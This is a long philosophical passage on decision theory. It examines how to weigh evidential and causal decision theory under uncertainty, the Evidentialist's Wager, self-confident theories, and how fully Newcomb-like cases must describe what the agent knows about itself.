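MacAskill uses the same idea to explain why people think Susan, the agent in his smoking lesion case, should smoke. He guesses that a typical smoker would accept a 10% chance of moving into the high-risk group, which makes the stakes only about ten times higher under EDT than under CDT. In the version with payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the stakes are more than 400 times higher under EDT, so an agent with even 1% credence in EDT should not smoke. People who still think Susan should smoke in that version may be imagining someone who can feel the craving.

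Nozick took the weights to measure the legitimate force of each principle, not uncertainty about which was correct. MacAskill objects that this leaves the size of the weights unexplained, whereas treating them as credences gives a principled way to set them.

### Adding values from rival theories

The weighing rule adds a value calculated by EDT to one calculated by CDT, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Moral uncertainty raises a serious version of this problem. For example, philosophers have no agreed way to compare how much is at stake in pushing a man off a bridge under a theory that counts lives and under one that forbids killing.

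MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) reply in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that the comparison is much easier for EDT and CDT, because both theories take the agent's utilities as given and disagree only about which probabilities to combine with them. When an act is evidence only for what it causes, the two theories give it the same value, which fixes a common scale.

The paper gives an example to show that this scale doesn't always favour EDT. A person plays Newcomb's problem for a charity, with $10,000 in the transparent box and possibly $20,000 in the opaque one, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Her evil twin always chooses as she does, but plays for half the money and gives it to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Under EDT, one-boxing is better by $9,600 in her own game, but the twin's matching choice offsets $4,800 of that, leaving a net gain of $4,800. Under CDT,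 two-boxing is better by $10,000, because she can't influence the twin. She should take one box only if her credence in EDT is above about 68%.

An agent can sometimes choose without putting the two theories' values on a common scale. If the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box may hold $1,000,000, a 99% predictor makes the two acts equally good under EDT, at $990,000 each. Two-boxing is better by $980,000 under CDT, so even an agent that is 90% sure of EDT has reason to take both boxes. But this argument shows only that uncertainty should break ties. A CDT advocate could accept it and still refuse to give up $1,000 in the standard problem for the sake of a theory they think is almost certainly false.

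### A regress of rules

An agent that doubts EDT and CDT should presumably also doubt the rule for weighing them. A rival rule is to act on the theory it finds most probable. An agent that is 99% sure of CDT takes one box under the weighing rule and both boxes under the rival. To decide between these rules, it needs credences in them and another rule for combining those credences, which it can also doubt. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that somebody will solve it. They also leave open what kind of "ought" is involved, since EDT and CDT are already theories of what an agent rationally ought to do.

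MacAskill thinks the regress objection proves too much, because considering doubts about decision theories but not about the weighing rule is no more arbitrary than considering doubts about the world but not about decision theories. He also points out that the regress often ends harmlessly, because every rule the agent takes seriously recommends the same act.

The regress doesn't always end. In one of MacAskill's examples, an agent has credence 18/23 in a rule that averages values and 5/23 in a cautious rule that averages their square roots. The averaging rule favors act A by 1, and the cautious rule favors act B by 4. Averaging these margins, weighted by credence, favors B by 20/23 to 18/23. Averaging their square roots favors A by 18/23 to 10/23. Each rule now favors the act it opposed before, and the cautious rule's margin is again four times as large. The rules switch again at every further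 level. MacAskill accepts that there is no fact about which act is most rational in such a case.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

The wager is an argument that an altruist should usually follow EDT, even with a much higher credence in CDT. Suppose the transparent box contains one dose of a life-saving cure, and the opaque box contains ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives in expectation than two-boxing under EDT, and one fewer under CDT. An agent with only 1% credence in EDT should therefore take both boxes.

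But the universe may contain many other people who face similar problems and reason in similar ways. If the agent takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, which raises the stakes under EDT. The stakes under CDT don't change, because the agent has no effect on these people. If one-boxing raises each person's chance of one-boxing by one percentage point, about 1,025 of them are enough to make one-boxing as good as two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives. They say the same argument favours FDT over CDT.

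Some people might tend to do the opposite of what the agent does. If they outnumbered the people who tend to do the same, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes under EDT would still decide the choice. Infinite universes are a harder problem, because the number of lives saved is infinite whatever the agent does. The paper adopts a principle that compares larger and larger regions around the agent, and acknowledges that this conflicts with a plausible principle about when one world is better than another.

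The wager also depends on the agent not fully knowing itself. An agent that already knows its beliefs, desires and decision rule may learn nothing more about similar people from its choice. In that case, no extra lives count under EDT, however many such people there are.

### When the choice is evidence about the theories

An agent's choice can also change its credence in the decision theories. In MacAskill's example, Sophie faces an opaque box that may hold a wish worth two million lives and a transparent box that holds a wish worth one million. The predictor is almost perfect, and she is nearly sure that the opaque box is full. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about two million lives and two-boxing about one million. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth about two million and two-boxing about three million.

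Sophie has 51% credence in EDT, and thinks that what ordinary people like her do in such cases is evidence about which theory is correct. If she takes one box, her credence in EDT will rise to 52%. If she takes both, it will fall to 40%. There are then two ways to weigh the theories:

- With her present credences, one-boxing scores 2 and two-boxing 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98.
- With the credences she would have after each act, one-boxing scores 2 and two-boxing 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

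The second method, which applies EDT's reasoning to the theories themselves, recommends two-boxing, even though Sophie can foresee that two-boxing will probably save a million fewer lives. MacAskill concludes that people who favour EDT because it makes agents richer can't use that argument for the second method.

Sophie must also be about 92% sure that she will take one box, because her 51% has to be an average of 52% and 40%, weighted by how likely she thinks each act is. Using 92% as the chance that the box is full lowers the values under CDT but doesn't change either recommendation.

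### Predicting an agent that weighs

A predictor has to predict how such agents weigh the theories, as well as which theory they believe. For example, suppose two people are told that the predictor is 90% accurate. One has a 0.2% credence in EDT and the other 0.1%. Both would say they were convinced of CDT, but under the weighing rule the first takes one box and the second takes both. A predictor who relied only on which theory they said they believed would wrongly expect the first to take both boxes.

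If the first person learned that the predictor worked this way, she would know her box was empty whatever she chose. Both theories would then recommend taking both boxes, and the prediction would come true.

The agent may also be trying to predict itself. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to follow EDT or CDT. The predictor can tell which theory people follow, and fills the opaque box only for EDT followers. Among people who don't know which theory they follow, 95% of EDT followers and 5% of CDT followers take one box. The agent plays several times, takes one box each time, and doesn't see the contents until the end.

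| Times it has taken one box | Its credence that it follows EDT | Chance the box is full if it takes one | Chance the box is full if it takes both | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 5% | One box |
| 1 | 95% | 99.7% | 50% | One box |
| 2 | 99.7% | 99.99% | 95% | One box |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.7% | One box |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99.99996% | 99.99% | Both boxes |

With each choice, the agent learns more about which rule it follows, so the next choice gives it less new evidence. After four games, g is below 0.001, the agent is almost certain that it follows EDT, and EDT recommends two-boxing. If the agent weighs the theories and gives EDT a 10% chance of being correct, it switches to two-boxing one game earlier.

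An agent that learns its decision rule by watching its own choices can reason as in Eells's metatickle defence, where the knowledge comes from introspection. It may then take both boxes without having changed its opinion about which decision theory is correct. Once it takes both boxes, it no longer fits the statistics it learned from, which described people who didn't know their rule. To predict such agents accurately, the predictor would have to know how much they had found out about themselves.

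### Using facts the agent can't access

The weighing rule treats someone with a 0.1% credence in EDT differently from someone with 0.2%, but few people could tell which of these credences they had. Isaacs and Levinstein start from this kind of limitation in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*. They argue that an agent's *decision situation*, which consists of its credences, utilities and available acts, is not luminous. A condition is *luminous*, in the philosopher Timothy Williamson's term, if an agent can know that it obtains whenever it does.

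EDT and CDT can still give a verdict when an agent is unsure what its own credences are, because they use the credences it actually has. But the verdict can be a bad one. Suppose Jane's credence that it will rain is one half, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not one half and costs her $1 if it is. The bet's expected value for her is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she takes it. She is certain to lose $1, because her credence in rain is in fact one half.

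Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a rational agent never chooses an act that must turn out worse than the alternative, given the agent's actual decision situation. They modify the existing theories to satisfy this principle.

1. Let D be the agent's actual decision situation.
2. Replace each of the agent's credences with its credence conditional on D.
3. Apply EDT or CDT to the new credences as usual.

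They call the results *self-confident* theories. Self-confident EDT scores an act by

Σ P(S | A and D) × U(A and S)

The agent's choice only has to depend on D, just as it depends on the agent's credences under any decision theory. The agent doesn't have to learn D. Conditional on D, Jane's credence is one half with probability 1, so she should refuse the bet according to both self-confident EDT and CDT.

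A bookmaker could even profit from Jane without knowing her credences. Suppose her credence in rain is either 60% or 40%, and she thinks each equally likely. Two tickets cost 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high. When her credence is high, she gives the first ticket a 30% chance of winning and buys it, but it can win only when her credence is low. When her credence is low, she buys the second ticket, which can win only when her credence is high, so she loses 25 cents either way. A self-confident theory would have her buy the other ticket in each case, because conditional on her actual credence, that ticket has a 40% chance of winning and is worth 40 cents to her.

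Isaacs and Levinstein also appeal to I. J. Good's theorem that an agent whose acts are independent of the states that matter should expect to choose at least as well with credences conditional on the truth about D as with its present ones. But the theorem doesn't cover the cases that divide EDT and CDT, where an EDT agent sometimes pays to avoid information. They answer that the conditional credences are more accurate, and that a theory that favors less accurate ones must be irrational. Supporters of EDT who one-box because they don't know what the predictor knows are unlikely to accept this.

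A more general objection is that a decision theory should guide the agent, but self-confident theories rely on facts the agent can't access. To win a nickel, a self-confident agent would bet its life that its decision situation is what it actually is, even if it expected to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary theories also fail to guide agents who don't know their own credences. This is a good reply for a designer, who can build a robot whose choices depend on its actual credences. It is less helpful to a person, because people can often estimate their credences well enough to follow EDT or CDT approximately, but can't choose to make their acts depend on something they don't know.

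### Not knowing what one can do

Options are the hardest part of the decision situation to handle, because an agent can't hedge over what it is able to do. Isaacs and Levinstein give the example of a man who reaches for $100 on the pavement, but his back gives out before he can pick it up. He thought picking up the money was one of his options, but it never was.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes an agent that believes its options are A and B when they are really A and C. B and C have higher expected utility than A. It seems wrong to tell the agent to do C, which it doesn't know about, or B, which it can't do. Schwarz suggests that models of rational agents should represent options with a special set of propositions that don't describe the acts themselves. *Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen 2018) argues that an agent's options are typically decisions it is certain it can make.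 This resembles Ahmed's answer to the version of the smoking lesion in which the hand slips, which is that the agent chooses only whether to try to smoke.

### A test on the smoking lesion

Isaacs and Levinstein apply their theory to a version of the smoking lesion in which someone offers Susan a Camel cigarette. She knows she would rather smoke than not, but doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is sure that people who prefer one of the brands are more likely to have a condition that causes cancer.

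Suppose that the condition affects 60% of people who prefer Camels and 10% of those who prefer Marlboros. Susan thinks each preference equally likely, and 80% of people who prefer Camels accept the cigarette, compared with 20% of those who prefer Marlboros. Her chance of having the condition is then 50% if she smokes and 20% if she refuses. If the condition always causes cancer, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, then EDT recommends refusing, because its expected value is $299,000 higher.

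Self-confident EDT uses Susan's actual preference. If she prefers Camels, her chance of having the condition is 60% whether or not she smokes, and if she prefers Marlboros, it is 10% either way. Smoking is better by $1,000 in both cases, so she can work out that she should smoke without finding out which brand she prefers. Self-confident EDT and CDT also give the right advice to Demski's robots in both the original and reversed versions.

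This gives EDT the benefit of the tickle defence without requiring the agent to notice anything, but it has the same limits. It works for Susan because the condition affects her choice only through her tastes. If the condition also biased her reasoning or made her hand slip, her choice would still be evidence of it, even given her credences, utilities and options.

Newcomb's problem has a similar gap if, as Neal suggests, people with the same beliefs and desires can differ only in which theory they follow. Isaacs and Levinstein define the decision situation D without the agent's decision rule, although they sometimes treat the rule as something a self-confident agent should bet on. In the first game in the table above, if D leaves out the rule, the chance of a full box is 95% given one-boxing and 5% given two-boxing, so self-confident EDT recommends taking one box. If D includes the rule,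 the two chances are equal, so it recommends taking both boxes. A self-confident theory therefore gives no definite advice to an agent that doesn't know which theory it follows unless we specify whether D includes the rule.

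## Must a case say what the agent knows about itself?

The advice of self-confident EDT depends on whether the agent's rule counts as part of its situation, and people who write Newcomb-like cases rarely settle such questions. Some philosophers think a case has no answer until its writer settles them, while others think it is enough to state the agent's probabilities. A few think certain cases make no sense however much detail anyone adds. One could also treat the omission as harmless, because the cases are about ordinary people, who know themselves only in part.

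### One story, several decision problems

Under EDT, a smoker who notices her craving should smoke and one who can't detect it should refrain, although the lesion and the payoffs are the same for both. This is the main reason to think a case has no verdict until its author describes what the agent knows about herself.

Isaac Levi thought Newcomb's problem was incomplete for a simpler reason. Neal reports that in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975), Levi took an accurate predictor to be one whose predictions are mostly right. This doesn't determine the probabilities that EDT uses. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 players take both boxes. A predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, so EDT values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000. Another predictor recognises all ten one-boxers and wrongly forecasts one-boxing for ten of the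 others. He is also right 99% of the time, but EDT now values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at about $11,100.

Neal answers that it is natural to require the same accuracy for players who take one box and players who take two, since the story is meant to give the predictor some skill. This requirement is sensible, and most authors probably intend it. But the accuracy figures still describe players in general, and a particular player may know something about herself that makes them wrong for her.

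In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, and they call the two players Fearful and Realist. Fearful thinks the predictor controls how likely each prediction is given each choice, and that he controls only how likely he is to make each choice, so he takes one box. Realist thinks the predictor controls only how likely each prediction is, and that she can choose with any probabilities she likes, whatever the prediction was, so she takes both boxes.

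Wolpert and Benford prove that the two sets of assumptions conflict. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and a player takes both boxes on 750 of 1,000 occasions.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Player takes both boxes | 75 | 675 | 750 |

The player takes both boxes 96% of the time when the predictor expects it and 25% of the time when the predictor doesn't. Realist assumed these percentages were equal. With a predictor who is better than chance, they can be equal only if the player always makes the same choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that anyone who states the problem must specify which game is being played, and that the predictor's exact accuracy is a distraction.

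Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the correlation between predictions and choices. Two-boxers don't have to deny this correlation, because CDT doesn't condition on the act.

Neal is right about CDT, but his answer doesn't help EDT, whose advice depends on whether the player's choice is evidence about the prediction. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, makes a similar point in reply to Reuben Stern, who suggests that the dispute between the theories is really about whether people can choose in a way that nobody could have predicted. Gallow replies that EDT's advice depends on whether they can, while CDT recommends the same act either way.

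Some cases have a verdict even if they don't say what the agent knows about itself. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the player knows about herself. In Murder Lesion, CDT's verdict also depends on the agent's opinion about its own choice. When a theory's verdict does depend on such information, a description that omits it covers several decision problems, each of which has a verdict.

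### Stipulating the agent's credences

A defender of the usual descriptions can reply that decision theories take an agent's probabilities and values as given, so an author who states them has stated the whole problem. On this view, the story about boxes only makes the problem easier to imagine.

Gallow's own version comes close to this. An evil genius has given you a sealed envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep, and you must decide whether to pay her £1,000. Years ago she scanned your brain and predicted your decision. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. Gallow states that, whether or not you pay, you are 60% sure she predicted your decision correctly.

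EDT values paying at £599,400 and refusing at £400,600, so it recommends paying. The 60% figures are supposed to reflect everything you know, including what you know about your urges and habits, so no further fact about your self-knowledge could change the calculation.

This is a good defence of EDT's verdict, but other theories need more than those two numbers. CDT's verdict also depends on whether paying can change the cheque, and Gallow's story makes clear that it can't. FDT's verdict depends on whether the scan gave the genius a model of how you decide or only showed her some feature that people who pay tend to have. You could be 60% sure in either case.

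Authors also make different stipulations under the name "Newcomb's problem", as Gallow shows by comparing the essays in the collection. Two authors can therefore dispute the right answer while discussing different decisions. José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. Joyce lists five conditions, one of which is that you are certain that you will perform an act if and only if your brain was in a corresponding state earlier. Price and Liu think you should regard your choice as causing the prediction, in which case EDT and CDT agree.

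### Whether a self-knowing agent could have those credences

A case can give an agent credences that the agent couldn't reasonably have. Gallow's 60% figures, like Neal's condition on Newcomb's problem, rule out an agent with the self-knowledge that Eells assumed, if the genius detects only factors that influence choice through beliefs, desires and deliberation.

There are exceptions. A program that knows its code but hasn't worked out its output can still treat its choice as evidence. An agent that knows its policy can too, if it believes that the predictor foresees its random departures from that policy.

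Bermúdez doubts that realistic people could have such credences. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez thinks that a person in a realistic case can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before choosing. The choice then provides no new information, so EDT agrees with CDT. Bermúdez challenges anyone who disagrees to provide "a fully described decision problem" and to explain how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires.

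Neal answers the challenge with his predictor who sorts people into groups, and whose players don't know what their own group tends to do. Groups differ in almost everything, including their fondness for popcorn and skill at backgammon, so they probably differ in how often they take one box. The predictor therefore needs only records for each group, and no unusual technology.

This answers Bermúdez's request for an explanation. But Neal's players have those credences only because they can't see the predictor's records. A player who could look up her group before choosing would be in the position Bermúdez describes.

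In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) holds that Newcomb's problem always requires the chooser not to know what caused the prediction. If she could find out, she could do the opposite, and the predictor would be wrong. Even a simple program could do this by following the rule "do whatever I was predicted not to do", so it doesn't require any mysterious free will. Cavalcanti adds that a program with access to all the relevant parts of its own algorithm would know the prediction in advance, and so would never face Newcomb's problem. He regards this as the essence of the tickle defence.

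His argument shows that no predictor can be right about every agent that learns the prediction, but a predictor might still be right about some of them. Neal discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. If a player takes both boxes when she sees the million and only one when she doesn't, the prediction must be wrong. If she does the reverse, the prediction must be right. But a player who can see the money learns nothing more about it from her choice, so Cavalcanti is right that EDT and CDT agree in this case. His claim about programs is weaker, because an agent can have access to an algorithm without having worked out what it does.

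He also considers a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the player to do well. This friend would always advise taking both boxes, which might seem a reason to do so. Cavalcanti replies that the player learns nothing about the contents from this advice, because it would be the same whatever was in the box.

Cavalcanti turns to quantum physics for a case in which the chooser's ignorance is guaranteed. Measurements on certain pairs of particles give correlated results even when the particles are far apart. On some interpretations, hidden properties of the particles determine the results. Nobody can know these properties, because anyone who did could use them to send signals faster than light. Cavalcanti builds bets on such measurements in which he thinks CDT gives bad advice. Whether he is right depends on disputed views about what causes the correlations, but the example does explain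 why the agent can't have the missing information.

### Descriptions that contradict themselves

Some philosophers think Newcomb's problem has a defect that no further detail could repair. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that nobody can understand the problem.

1. If the player didn't believe that the contents of the opaque box depended on a prediction, she would have no reason to leave the $1,000. So she must believe that the predictor forecast how many boxes she will take.
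2. This means how many she will take in some particular circumstances. They can't be circumstances in which she lacks that belief, since the answer would then trivially be two.
3. So they must be circumstances in which she believes that the predictor forecast how many boxes she will take.
4. That last phrase needs the same explanation, and so on without end.

Maitzen and Wilson infer that a full description would be infinitely long. They accept that, by a similar argument, the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is incomprehensible, which is some reason to doubt their argument.

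It also seems to confuse identifying a choice with describing everything the chooser believes. A predictor can forecast what the woman in a certain room will do at noon, and she can believe he has done so, without either of them listing her beliefs at noon. Similarly, the programs in the five-and-ten problem refer to their own code in a finite number of symbols.

One could drop the predictor and state that the opaque box is probably full if the player takes only that box. Maitzen and Wilson reply that this leads to another regress. A rational player gives one-boxing a probability above zero only if she accepts the statement. But the conditional probability in the statement is defined only if she already gives one-boxing a probability above zero.

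However, two conditions can both be true even if each requires the other. A player who is 50% sure that she will take one box, and who thinks the predictor is 99% accurate, satisfies both. The argument also assumes that a rational player assigns zero probability to any act she should reject, which Hájek denies. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) also defends the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson.

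Neal quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's broader claim that no conceivable situation has all the features people naturally take Newcomb's problem to have. One consistent example would refute this claim, and Neal's predictor with group records is such an example unless the intended problem requires a nearly perfect predictor.

Other combinations of assumptions are inconsistent. A lesion can't make smoking more common in a population where everyone follows EDT and has accurate beliefs, and an infallible predictor can't show his prediction to someone who always does the opposite of what is predicted. Adding detail won't help in either case, so the author has to give up one of the assumptions. But a short description that leaves those assumptions out is consistent if there is at least one consistent way to complete it.

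### Reading the cases as about ordinary people

Lewis wanted a decision theory to serve agents who don't know their own minds. If the cases are about such agents, readers can take their limited self-knowledge for granted, and an author doesn't need to mention it. Neal's conditions for the standard problem include that the players are human beings, and he addresses his argument to "you".

Real examples support this reading. Gallow mentions voters who care only about the result of an election. Their voting is evidence that people like them are voting too, although one vote will almost certainly make no difference. Calvinists believe that God decided long ago who would go to heaven, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being chosen. Their theology may be false, but they still have to decide what to do while believing it. They can't tell by introspection whether they are chosen, so their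 conduct may be the best evidence they have.

Bermúdez agrees that people face these decisions, but thinks EDT and CDT recommend the same acts. Whether their recommendations match depends on how much the person already knows. A voter may learn a lot from her own vote if she has no idea what people like her will do, but she learns little if she has already seen reliable turnout figures.

Leaving readers to decide what the agent knows about itself is a problem because a small difference in that knowledge can reverse EDT's advice, as with the smoker who senses a faint urge. Ordinary people know something about themselves, but "an ordinary person" doesn't specify how much, so it doesn't settle which advice applies.

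Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, avoids the difficulty by stipulating that a player has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everyone else who faces the problem. The stipulation is clear, but readers couldn't assume it about an ordinary person.

### Separating the theory, the model and the act

Sjölander complains that decision theorists use models that leave key concepts vague, and often claim that one theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes equations like those he applied to the smoking lesion, which have separate variables for the theory an agent follows, its subjective model of the world and its act. He treats an agent as a particular combination of values for the unexplained factors behind those variables. EDT and CDT agents both go by population averages. Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, under which an agent estimates what each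 act would bring to that agent in particular. Suppose that 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off not smoking, and that an act is worth 1 to those it suits and 0 to the rest. If everyone follows CDT with a correct model, everyone smokes and the average value is 0.7. Under personal decision theory, again with a correct model, each person does what suits them and the average is 1.

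Personal decision theory requires a great deal of self-knowledge. The agent's own combination of factors determines the outcome of each act, so an agent with a correct personal model of Newcomb's problem would know what was in the opaque box. Sjölander points out that it makes little sense to distinguish evidential from causal utility at the personal level. An agent that already knows the exact outcome of each act learns nothing more about that outcome by performing the act.

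He compares the theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker chose each one for everybody to follow. Assuming that the agents' models are correct and that the choice of theory affects people's utility only through their acts, he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT and that personal decision theory does best.

Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory a player follows. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus that probability if everyone follows EDT. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. CDT then scores higher than EDT only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

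| What the predictor uses | Δ | Theory with the higher average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and education only | 0 | CDT | $1,000 |
| Signs of how the player reasons | 0.8 | EDT | $799,000 |

The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the comparison shows that to say which theory "does better", an author must specify what the predictor detects. The comparison doesn't settle what an individual player should do, because a two-boxer can agree that a policy-maker should sometimes promote EDT and still think that someone facing boxes that are already full or empty should take both.

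Sjölander's framework also omits one kind of self-knowledge. It has a variable for the theory an agent follows, but his EDT agents judge an act by the average for everyone who performs it, and don't use their knowledge of their own theory as evidence. If one of them did, it would have to ask how often the box is full for EDT followers who take both boxes, and his model contains no such people.

### What a complete description would state

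Maitzen and Wilson quote a standard wording of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher Richmond Campbell. The table compares it with what EDT, CDT and FDT need in order to give a verdict in such cases.

| What to state | What Campbell provides | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The payoffs, and what the player cares about | The sums of money, but not whether she cares about anything else | Every theory uses them |
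| What the act can influence | The predictor fills the box before the player decides | CDT ignores what the act can't influence |
| The predictor's accuracy for each act | He is "almost 100 per cent reliable" overall | EDT needs a figure for each act |
| What the predictor detects | He made a detailed study of the player's personality and past behaviour | FDT needs to know whether he models her decision |
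| How earlier players decided | There is enormous evidence of reliability, but no description of the players | The record may not apply to someone who decides differently |
| What the player knows of her urges, beliefs, desires and rule or program | Nothing | This knowledge may screen off her choice |
| How likely she thinks each choice is | Nothing | EDT can't divide by zero, and CDT may need this when neither act dominates |

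Campbell also says that the player is practically certain the predictor will be right this time. That is not the credence EDT needs. Suppose she is 99.9% sure she will take both boxes, and certain that the predictor expects her to. She is then 99.9% sure he is right, but she thinks the opaque box is empty whichever choice she makes, so EDT recommends taking both.

Campbell could settle what EDT recommends without filling in every row. He could add that the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and 99% of the time about people who take both, and that nothing the player knows about herself changes either figure for her, which is essentially Neal's condition. EDT then recommends one box. To settle what FDT recommends, he would also have to say whether the study of her personality gave the predictor a model of how she decides. CDT recommends both boxes without any of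 these additions.
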